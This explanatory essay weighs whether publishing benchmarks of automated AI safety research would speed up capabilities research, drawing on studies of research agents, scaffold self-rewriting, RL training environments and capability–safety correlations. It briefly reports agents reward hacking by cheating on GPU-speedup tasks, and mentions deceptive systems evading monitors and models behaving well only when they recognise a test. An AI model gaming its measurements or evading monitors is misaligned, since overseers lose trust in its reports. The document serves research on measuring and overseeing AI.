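# Why fear of speeding up AI capabilities deters publishing benchmarks of automated safety research

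## What a test of automated safety research is, and what the worry says

Automated safety research is AI safety research done wholly or partly by AI systems. Most of the leading AI companies have declared it part of their strategy, according to *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Anyone who relies on such research needs to know how good the systems are at it, and the usual way to find out is to build a benchmark. Some safety researchers hesitate to publish one because they fear it would mostly reward general skill at AI research, and so help companies automate the development of more capable AI.

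A benchmark, or test, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a system's score is the share it gets right. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-initiated review of the science, also includes in its definition that the tasks should represent real-world use.

Because the tasks stay the same and a computer usually does the marking, a developer can score a system, change it, score it again and keep the change if the score rose. Researchers call this hill-climbing. Fixed tasks are also vulnerable to contamination, in which the tasks or their answers leak into a system's training data. The system can then reproduce answers it was trained on, which makes its score too high. A common remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks are kept hidden from the developers of the systems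 being tested.

### What a research agent does

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To do research, it needs an agent scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work on long tasks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop: the scaffold gives the model the work so far, runs any command in the model's reply, adds the output to the work so far and repeats. The commands read and write files, run programs and search the web. The model and scaffold together make an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says such agents can plan, adapt and act on their surroundings "with little to no human oversight".

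*PostTrainBench* is a benchmark of such agents, though not of safety research. It gives an agent a small language model, one GPU (the type of chip developers use to train AI) and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test by post-training. Post-training is the stage after a model's first, very large round of training, when developers refine what it can do and how it behaves.

In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had ten hours to make a four-billion-parameter Google model better at writing short Python programs. It drew up a to-do list, checked the clock and the GPU, and tested the model before training it. The model solved none of 20 sample problems. Claude then searched the web for training data and wrote a training program with a filter against contamination. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after almost six hours with 38 per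 cent of the work done. With less than four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and traced an error to a missing configuration file. The model then scored 28.7 per cent. A last training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 per cent. The whole run took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees.

That log contains little scientific insight but a lot of coding, debugging, budgeting time and reading results. These tasks take general research skill, meaning the abilities that any AI research needs. Safety-specific skill means abilities that matter much more for safety research than for capabilities research. A likely example is seeing how a deceptive system might get past the program that monitors it.

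### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, or cheaper to train and run. Safety research aims to make them safe, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Hobbhahn defines safety work broadly, to include monitoring, computer security, "control" (limiting the damage an untrustworthy system could do) and alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the behaviour, goals and values that people intend.

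Safety research and capabilities research often differ in little besides their aim. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts both as AI research and development and lists the same steps for each: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI research automation is the use of AI systems for any of those steps, whatever the aim. The overlap is clearest in post-training, which Rank and colleagues credit with major gains in safety as well as gains in tool use and reasoning.

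This kind of overlap makes capabilities spillover possible, in which work done for safety unintentionally speeds up capabilities research. How much spillover matters depends partly on one's goal. Hobbhahn argues for differential progress, meaning faster progress in safety relative to capabilities, whatever the overall pace. Someone with that goal can accept some spillover as long as safety gains more, but there is much less reason to accept it if the main goal is to slow AI development.

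### One task from start to finish

Suppose a test of automated safety research gives an agent a language model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one GPU and eight hours. The agent must make the model less sycophantic without lowering its general ability. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to flatter or agree with their users at the expense of accuracy. For example, a sycophantic model answers a question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user asks, "Are you sure?"

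The task is invented, but its details follow the design of a similar experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the same problem, with a longer time limit, to Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are agents that run on Claude models.

The agent first reads a briefing that defines sycophancy, lists the benchmarks that will count, gives the untrained model's score on each and states the rules, but contains no test questions. It then consults the published literature and chooses a method. In one method from the project, the small model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and the model writes two replies, one that keeps to the answer and one that gives in. Training then makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely.

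Next the agent writes the code that produces the pairs and trains the model on them. It may not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so any gain has to come from the method. Training takes about half an hour. The agent then submits the trained model to a separate program, the evaluator, which returns only scores. If the scores are low, the agent revises the method or tries another. Scoring takes up to half an hour, so the agent has time for perhaps six or seven rounds in eight hours. At the end it reports the method, the data and the result. Chen and colleagues had their agents describe each method before training, so that no agent could adjust the reasoning to fit the outcome.

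The score works as follows. Say that three sycophancy benchmarks count, one on factual answers, one on feedback about a user's work and one on advice about personal conflicts, each with a top mark of 1. For each benchmark the evaluator computes how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If the small model goes from 0.40 to 0.64 on the first benchmark, from 0.50 to 0.55 on the second and from 0.60 to 0.76 on the third, it closes 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40 of the gap to 1.0. The agent's score is the geometric mean of these fractions, the cube root of their product, which is about 0.25. The ordinary average would be 0.30. The geometric mean is lower because the gains are uneven, and an agent that left the model's score on the second benchmark unchanged would score zero.

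General ability does not count toward that number. The evaluator tests it separately with 300 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 prompts that check whether the model follows instructions, and disqualifies a method if the trained model does clearly worse than the untrained one on any of the three sets. Chen and colleagues calculate that this check catches only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points, so it can detect a collapse in ability but can miss a smaller loss. Another sycophancy benchmark, which the briefing never mentions, tests whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar material.

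Much safety research is not like this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, many of them so hard to supervise that a result can look convincing and still contain a critical error that nobody notices. No evaluator scores such tasks within half an hour. Benchmark builders will therefore tend to choose tasks like the sycophancy one, which are probably also the ones that most resemble ordinary AI engineering.

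### How this differs from a safety benchmark

People often confuse a test of safety research with a safety benchmark, which scores how a model itself behaves, such as whether it flatters, deceives or helps with a crime. There are many safety benchmarks, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a core of 40 for agents alone. The confusion is understandable because the sycophancy task includes safety benchmarks. But the evaluator runs them on the small model and gives the score to the agent that trained it. An agent could therefore get top marks despite being a flatterer itself, or fail despite being honest because its code does not run.

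Some researchers keep the two kinds of test apart. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviews 80 benchmarks of whether agents are themselves safe or secure, and leaves out those that assess how well agents perform safety or security work. Chan and colleagues put the two under different headings in their list of things to track. They treat performance on research tasks as an early sign of how far automation could go, and tests for misaligned behaviour as an indication of how much oversight the systems need.

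The worry about publishing depends on this difference. A company that hill-climbs the sycophancy *task* gets a better research agent, which it can also use for research unrelated to sycophancy, whereas hill-climbing a sycophancy benchmark gives it, at best, a less sycophantic model. If the briefing named a mathematics benchmark instead of the sycophancy ones, it would describe a task very like those in *PostTrainBench*.

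### The argument against publishing

Set out in steps, the worry has four premises:

1. A public test of automated safety research gives AI developers a target to optimise for.
2. Such a test mostly rewards general research skill.
3. Better general research skill in AI systems speeds up capabilities research.
4. That speed-up costs more than the measurement is worth.

Therefore researchers who build such a test should not publish it. The numbered steps are a reconstruction of the argument. Safety researchers have voiced the worry in general terms, but no documented case has come to light of researchers withholding a finished benchmark of safety research because of it. The section "What safety researchers and funders have said about publishing" covers what people have said, including in a 2023 survey.

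The first three premises are matters of degree, and they roughly multiply together. If a test attracts hardly any effort from developers, it does little harm even if the skills it rewards are very general. And if a test rewards mainly safety-specific skill, capabilities research gains little, however hard developers optimise for it.

The record of *PostTrainBench* gives premise 1 some support. Since it appeared, several teams have built systems that raise scores on it, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a way to generate many training tasks of the same kind. It is harder to say whether these teams would have done much the same without a public test. On premise 3, Chan and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, and the more capable systems that result improve it further. They add that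 limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work could slow this loop. The section "How a published test could speed up AI research and development" examines both premises.

Hobbhahn can be cited on either side of premise 2 (see "Whether a test of safety research mostly rewards general research skill"). He expects the automation of research to look "fairly similar across most domains", which suggests that an agent good at one kind of research would be good at the others. But he also thinks building evaluations takes a much narrower skill than AI research in general. How much a test rewards general research skill may well differ from task to task, in which case a designer could choose tasks with less spillover.

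Premise 4 weighs the harms of publishing against the benefits. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially when AI systems hide their misbehaviour. If that is right, an equal boost to research skill would speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and spillover would do a lot of harm. But better measurement of safety research would also be worth more, and they recommend developing more evaluations of such tasks. "When the benefit of publishing exceeds the risk" discusses this trade-off, which depends on three factual questions covered in their own sections: what a private test can still achieve ("Ways to keep a test private, and what each one prevents"), what existing tests already cover ("How well the automation of capabilities and safety research is measured"), and why there are not more of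 them ("Whether caution is what left safety automation poorly measured").

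## How a published test could speed up AI research and development

A published benchmark consists of tasks (the instructions and files an agent works from), a grader (the program that marks its work), and the scores of different systems. A developer who wants a better research agent can tune a scaffold on the tasks, train a model on them, study the scores to see where current systems fail, or advertise a high score to attract money. Tuning and training require both the tasks and the grader, but published scores are enough for advertising and sometimes for finding weaknesses.

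### Tuning the scaffold

A developer can hill-climb on a benchmark by changing only the scaffold, for example how it picks the next experiment or how much of its past work it shows the model. The grader has to work without human help, because a developer who tries a hundred changes must have every task graded a hundred times.

AI agents can now make the changes as well. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system that improves a research agent by rewriting its scaffold. They work at Weco AI, which makes research agents.

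AIDE² consists of two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent gets code and a measurable goal for each task, and it edits the code until it has spent a fixed sum, seeing a score after each edit. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score across all tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent along with their grades, and rewrites the highest-graded version so far. Every version had the same budget and ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so a higher grade had to come from the scaffold or from luck.

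Weco built its own selection benchmark, the set of tasks used to decide which rewrites to keep. In some tasks the agent had to train a model to reach a target, in others it had to solve algorithm puzzles like those in programming contests, and in the rest it had to improve another AI system's scaffold. Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

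Rewrites were selected for raising the grade on the selection benchmark, so a rising grade there proves little by itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran several versions on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, and MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The WeatherBench 2 task was to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. In FML-Bench, agents try to improve on existing methods in machine-learning research code. Higher scores are better throughout, and the figures after the ± are standard errors.

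| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | FML-Bench (improvement, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Version from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Version from step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
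| Human-designed agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both rewritten versions beat the starting agent on all four, so the gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks. It is less clear whether the final version beats the human-designed agent. It is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but the human-designed agent did no better than the starting agent there, which makes it a weak baseline. The two score about the same on FML-Bench. On MLE-Bench, the final version leads by 0.014, about the size of the combined error.

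The weather result is the most surprising because the selection benchmark contained nothing similar to the weather task. But it is based on that one task, with three attempts per agent. The rewritten versions also lead largely because they were more consistent. Both found much the same improvement in every attempt, while the starting agent and the human-designed agent each found a comparable improvement at most once.

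Some gains did not carry over. The last rewrites, between steps 47 and 85, did not improve scores on MLE-Bench or WeatherBench 2. Srikanth and colleagues also tested the scaffolds with stronger models. With Claude Fable 5, the final scaffold scored within one standard error of the starting scaffold on MLE-Bench. On ALE-Bench, however, the final scaffold helped all three models they tried. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while the much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting one.

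The rewrites worked on unfamiliar tasks partly because little in them is specific to one field. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and showed the model the full history of the run at every step. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which made the text it sent to the model about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

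A test of automated safety research would probably reward such changes too, because an agent trying to make a model less sycophantic also has to decide which attempt to build on and what to remember. This is an inference, since the selection benchmark had no family of safety tasks. Results on FML-Bench offer some indirect support. *FML-bench* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 18 tasks, some on privacy, fairness and robustness and others on how well systems learn. A scaffold selected on ordinary AI engineering did better on this mixture, but the average doesn't show which tasks improved. The worry about publishing also concerns transfer in the opposite direction, from safety research to ordinary AI engineering.

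Hill-climbing fails when a score rises without a real improvement. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the current version on the scores the agent could see and lost only on the hidden data. A developer who relied only on the visible scores would have kept them. Anyone who has the tasks can easily fix this by hiding part of the data from their own agent.

Another possible failure is reward hacking, in which an agent raises the measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small GPU programs and checked whether the programs were still faster inside a real training run. By this criterion, the starting agent cheated in 55 per cent of cases, the final version in 32 per cent and the human-designed agent in 39 per cent. Hill-climbing produced an agent that cheated less here, even though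 nobody had selected for that.

The compute required is a limit that is harder to overcome. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses AIRS-Bench, a public set of 20 machine-learning research tasks that gives an agent 24 hours on a high-end GPU for each. Testing 99 rewrites once on every task would take up to 47,520 GPU-hours. A single run per task is also noisy, so a rewrite that scores well by luck can send the whole search in the wrong direction.

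AIDE² also bears on premise 3, that better research skill speeds up capabilities research. If an improved agent were also better at improving agents, each round could speed up the next. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having either the version from step 47 or the human-designed agent do the rewriting, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average grades ended at 0.780 for the rewritten agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The rewritten agent got near its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but they call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. Their work supports a modest version of premise 3, in which a better scaffold gets more out of the same research budget, but it does not yet show that the process keeps accelerating.

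### Training a model on the tasks

Unlike a scaffold, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Developers call the files, tools and software that the model acts on during this process a reinforcement-learning environment. A benchmark of research agents already has most of what such an environment needs. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists MLE-Bench as an environment, along with PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published AI research.

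The most direct method is to train a model on the benchmark's own tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained a small model, with three billion parameters, on each of 12 MLE-Bench competitions for one to three days on eight GPUs. The model then outscored far larger models, which had no such training, on eight of the 12. In a competition to mark school essays, its score rose from 0.331 to 0.746, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.794. But days of training on one competition make a model good at that competition, which is still far from being good at research.

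A more general gain requires many different tasks, and research tasks are slow to run. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that running an agent's code once on MLE-Bench took 196 seconds on average, because the datasets are large. An agent may run code many times in one attempt, and reinforcement learning compares several attempts at every task. To make training faster, Zhou and colleagues, who work at Meta, used 60 MLE-Bench tasks as seeds for new ones. One language model reduced a task to its structure and moved it to another subject, so that sorting photographs of animals might become grading damage to roads. Other models wrote a task description, a grader and a tiny dataset with a hidden rule for the agent to discover. This produced 848 training tasks, on which code took about 14 seconds to run.

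They trained three models on these tasks and tested them on 22 MLE-Bench competitions that they had not used as seeds. After training, the smallest model reached medal level in five competitions, up from three. The middle one went from four to five, and the largest, with 30 billion parameters, from three to six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached medal level in seven. These are real gains for small models, but each is just one to three competitions, and the gains varied with the scaffold. In the AIDE scaffold, the ancestor of Weco's agent, the 30-billion-parameter model reached medal level in three competitions both before and after training.

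Zhou and colleagues prefer training to scaffold work because they think scaffolds don't give a model robust, transferable skill. In their tests, one untrained model won medals in 27 per cent of competitions with one scaffold and 9 per cent with another. This difference is good evidence that scaffolds matter, but it only weakly supports the claim that a good scaffold stops working on new tasks. The AIDE² results suggest that at least some scaffold improvements transfer.

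For someone deciding whether to publish, the expansion of 60 tasks into 848 may matter more than the size of the gains. A developer can model a large training set on a small test without training on any of the original tasks. Contamination filters look for copies of test questions in training data, so they would probably miss most of the new tasks.

How useful the pattern is for training depends on the tasks. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at leading AI companies, smaller laboratories and start-ups that build environments. The interviewees cared most about graders that a model cannot cheat. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

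Much safety research fits these requirements badly. The imaginary sycophancy task has an automatic grader, but it allows an agent eight hours on a GPU, so 64 attempts could take 512 GPU-hours. A developer might shrink the task by using a smaller model and less data, as Zhou and colleagues did with theirs. But even experts struggle to judge the results of the "fuzzy" tasks described earlier, and without a trustworthy grader, published task descriptions don't give a developer anything reliable to train on.

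### Finding weak spots, and the Steiner thread

A test can also help a developer decide what to work on. In the *PostTrainBench* log described earlier, Claude lost almost six hours to a training run that was too big for the time available. If many logs showed the same mistake, a team could train its agent to estimate running times first. Detailed results and logs are more useful for this than a total score, from which a team may learn that its agent is behind a competitor's but not why.

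Charlie Steiner raised this concern in a thread on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. He asked people who regard capabilities benchmarks as safety work to explain the idea. He wrote that knowing how good models are at machine-learning tasks was not much use for his own work, and that he was unsure what legislators would do with it. But he could easily see how it would help someone building an AI to do machine-learning research learn where to improve.

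Some replies defended the benefits of measurement, such as giving regulators thresholds to act on, while three others disputed the harm. One commenter suggested that the leading laboratories already have internal benchmarks, so a public one mostly informs everyone else. A commenter posting as throwaway 2025 argued that a shortage of benchmarks does not hold capabilities back, and that adding more is very unlikely to make a significant difference. Another recalled an argument that a benchmark whose tasks cover only a small part of the field can be good for measuring a skill but of limited use for training it.

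Later reports on how laboratories obtain training environments support the reply about internal tests, at least for the largest companies. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build their own. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies had recently brought much more of this work in-house. They do so partly to keep their training priorities secret and partly because they already have experts in fields such as AI research. A company that trains research agents must already be scoring them, and it can read its own logs. It would therefore learn little new about ordinary research skill from an outside test of safety research.

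Smaller developers, by contrast, can use an open collection of environments that Dataconomy says the start-up Prime Intellect runs for them. Barber and Denain note that the company offers bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Even at Meta, Zhou and colleagues took their seeds from a public benchmark. They may have done so only because readers of a published paper want familiar tasks, but it shows that researchers at a large company will use a public test when one exists. Weco, though a small company, built its own selection benchmark and used public ones as a check.

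The reply from throwaway 2025 is harder to judge, because a benchmark can serve as guidance on where to improve or as training material. One more benchmark probably does add little guidance, but training tasks are in short supply. Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck" for scaling capabilities, and Dataconomy reports that demand has outgrown what the laboratories build themselves.

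A single public test would probably do little to relieve that shortage for a large developer. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though unusually complex ones can cost $20,000. A public test with 20 tasks would then save a developer $4,000 to $40,000, or $400,000 if every task were worth $20,000. Barber and Denain also cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Even a $400,000 saving would be less than 0.04% of that amount.

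A well-made test may be worth more than its price suggests, though. The interviewees complained less about the number of tasks than about keeping quality up while making more, and several described a long struggle to write graders that models could not cheat. One thought the people best at this work were probably those who create benchmarks that others use. When a safety researcher publishes 20 carefully checked tasks, others benefit from that skill and can copy the tasks or make more like them. On this evidence, throwaway 2025 was probably right about the overall effect of any one benchmark, but his or her reasoning leaves out training.

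The argument that a narrow test makes a poor training target is strong when developers train directly on its tasks, as with the three-billion-parameter model that practised single competitions. It is weaker when they use the test as a seed, since Zhou and colleagues obtained some improvement on unfamiliar competitions from 60 tasks. AIDE² transferred more widely, but Weco had chosen varied tasks so that rewrites specific to one kind of problem would be rejected. Its success is therefore little evidence of what a developer could gain from a test that covers only one area of safety research.

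Developers can also increasingly generate their own training material instead of relying on outside tests. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trains research agents in automatically generated environments and evaluates them on public benchmarks, including MLGym, which has 13 tasks. The more training material developers can generate, the less they gain from the tasks in a published test, although they may still want the test as an independent check on progress.

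### Publicity

A benchmark score can attract investment even if engineers learn nothing from it. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) observed that AI companies publish benchmark results to impress investors, researchers and consumers. A commenter in Steiner's thread applied this point to safety work. Some researchers build tests to convince doubters that AI is advancing quickly, and some of those doubters have money to invest. A test that persuades doubters may lead them to regulate AI or to fund it.

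Developers can easily use tests of AI research to make bold claims about their systems. In November 2025, the start-up Intology announced Locus as "the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI R&D" and presented it as a step change in what AI scientists can do (Intology, 2025). The claim about outperforming experts relied on RE-Bench, a public benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. To make that claim, Intology needed a high score on a well-known test that included human results for comparison.

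Publicity of this kind loses its effect when people don't believe the score. One forum commenter objected that Intology had published no paper, so outsiders had almost no way to check the result, and doubted that a scaffold could improve existing models so much. An advertisement may also overstate what a sound score shows. Weco describes its human-designed agent as one of the strongest on FML-Bench, but Srikanth and colleagues themselves add that the gaps between the leading agents are small compared with the variation between runs.

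It is also hard to tell how much investment a score attracts. Intology used a benchmark to promote itself in its announcement, but this does not show that anyone invested because of it, or that the money would otherwise have stayed out of AI. A low score could make investors more cautious. A test of safety research might be a weaker advertisement than RE-Bench, because its results would be about making AI safe, but a start-up with a high score could easily present it as proof that its agent does good research of any kind.

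## Whether a test of safety research mostly rewards general research skill

The worry about publishing assumes that a test of safety research mostly rewards general research skill. The evidence on this is mostly indirect.

### Which steps the two kinds of research share

The table divides a safety project into seven steps. The division is a judgement, and other people would draw some of the lines elsewhere.

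| Step | What capabilities research needs too | What mainly safety research needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Knowing what others have tried | Judging which failures could do serious harm |
| Deciding how to measure it | Making a score cheap and reliable | Making a score that a deceptive model can't easily pass |
| Finding a method | Reading papers, combining known techniques | Knowing why earlier fixes for the same failure broke down |
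| Building data and code | Nearly all of it | Good examples of the bad behaviour |
| Running the experiment | All of it | Almost nothing |
| Analysing the results | Statistics, finding bugs, allowing for noise | Asking whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test |
| Judging whether the fix will last | Checking that it works on larger models | Checking that it survives deliberate attempts to get round it |

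Safety-specific skill matters most at the beginning and end of a research project. The steps in between are largely the same as in other research, and they are also the easiest to grade automatically.

In the sycophancy task described earlier, as in the project it follows, people complete the opening steps before the agent starts. In that project, Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, picked several benchmarks for each and checked that the benchmarks were sound. For jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with a harmful request), they picked benchmarks that disguise the request in three different ways, so that a method could not succeed by blocking just one trick. The agents then supplied the methods, the code and the persistence. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for promising methods.

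They also ran an experiment that bears on how much safety expertise such a task rewards. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The 30 runs that each started from one of these ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The variety of methods the agents tried stayed flat or fell slightly while their scores kept rising, so the gains probably came more from refining methods than from finding new kinds.

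If ideas from experienced safety researchers don't raise the score, the task probably doesn't reward much of what those researchers know and the agents lack. A good score may still require safety knowledge that the agents already had, since every run began with a survey of the published literature, including earlier fixes for the same failure. For a developer deciding what to improve, the consequences are similar either way, because more safety insight would add little to the score.

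### An invented example of lost points

Suppose a test of safety research is worth 200 points and an agent gets 100. Someone reads the logs and traces 70 of the lost points to coding and experiment errors, such as crashed training runs, and the other 30 to safety-specific mistakes. For example, the agent trained a model to sound less flattering and didn't notice that the model still gave in to users on matters of fact.

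A developer who fixes only the coding and experiment errors raises the score from 100 to as much as 170 points, or from 50 to 85 per cent. These fixes teach the agent nothing about safety, but they will also reduce its errors in capabilities research. Fixing even half of the coding and experiment errors adds 35 points, more than the 30 from fixing every safety-specific mistake. Unless the safety mistakes are much easier to fix, the developer will start with the coding and experiment errors.

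The real gain would probably be smaller, because an agent whose training run crashes never gets far enough to misjudge the result. In the example, the agent completed the engineering on work worth 130 points but lost 30 of them, about 23 per cent, to safety-specific mistakes. If it makes such mistakes at the same rate on the 70 points of repaired work, it loses another 16 and finishes with 154. Safety-specific mistakes then account for all 46 points it still loses.

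How much a test rewards general skill therefore depends on the agents taking it. The same tasks can mostly reward engineering skill until agents become good at engineering, and then mostly reward safety-specific skill. A test might therefore help capabilities research much less than it would have two years earlier. This holds only if the tasks stay the same. If a designer keeps the test difficult by requiring longer and more complicated experiments, agents will make engineering errors again.

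Sorting real errors would be harder than sorting invented ones. One way to sort them is to give the agent working code, rerun the task and count how many of the lost points it recovers. Some errors would still be hard to classify. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of research into the inner workings of language models, agents often designed a sensible comparison and then misread the measurements. That error occurs in safety research, but reading measurements correctly is a general skill.

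### Measuring the overlap across many models

Another approach is to compare scores across many models instead of using the logs. If models that are more capable in general also do better on a safety test, general ability probably accounts for much of the score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) made this comparison for many safety benchmarks. The models it tested are now old, but the method is still useful.

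They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A technique called principal component analysis then gave each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the weighted total spread the models out as widely as possible:

capability score of a model = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

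Here each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one ability benchmark tended to do well on the rest.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

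| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
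| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. Ren and colleagues worried about "safetywashing", in which a company presents a more capable model as progress in safety. They also concluded that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would have high correlations. Judgement alone may also be a poor guide to which steps of research are shared and which are specific to safety.

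In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran a similar check on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers and measured the models' ability with exam-style questions from MMLU, which covers a wide range of subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

Of the four benchmarks, R-Judge comes closest to a skill that safety researchers use. The model reads 571 logs of what agents did and identifies the unsafe ones. How closely a model's score followed its ability depended on the scoring rule. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe logs and the share of harmless logs that the model labels correctly, correlated 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. Specificity, the share of harmless logs labelled correctly, correlated only 0.16 with MMLU and 0.07 with GPQA.

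A measure can be independent of general ability because it leaves out half of the task. Specificity might appeal to someone looking for a test with little spillover, but it doesn't measure whether a model catches unsafe logs. A model that calls every log harmless has perfect specificity and would be useless as a monitor. R-Judge's official score has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues calculate that always answering "unsafe" would earn 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe and unsafe logs apart to some extent.

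Their results also show that correlations across a small group of models can be misleading. Specificity correlated 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models and 0.16 across 20. Among seven models, specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Across 18 models, that correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

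### What a study of research skill would require

Both studies looked at how models behave, so their figures can't simply be applied to tests of how well agents do research. For example, more capable chat models did worse on the sycophancy benchmark, but a more capable agent would probably do better at making another model less sycophantic, because that work is largely engineering.

One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons supports the same conclusion. General ability correlated 0.60 with success on a set of customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with refraining from blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they almost doubled the number of models. Research tasks are more like the customer-service tasks, in that an agent either gets the work done or fails.

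Tan and colleagues tried the correlation method on a test of research skill and reported a correlation of 0.80 with a general ability index. But they had comparable data for only four models, and four models ranked at random would reach 0.80 or more one time in six.

A convincing study would need about 20 agents or more, because Wang and colleagues' figures changed a lot between seven or nine models and about 20. All the models should run in the same scaffold, since changing the scaffold can triple an agent's score on MLE-Bench. Ability should also be measured on capabilities research, for instance with MLE-Bench and *PostTrainBench*. Wang and colleagues point out that MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge, not planning or tool use, which are much of what a research agent does.

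This would be expensive. If 20 agents each tried 20 eight-hour tasks three times, the safety half of the study alone would take 9,600 GPU-hours. Fewer attempts would save money but make the scores noisier, and noise makes correlations look lower than they are. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

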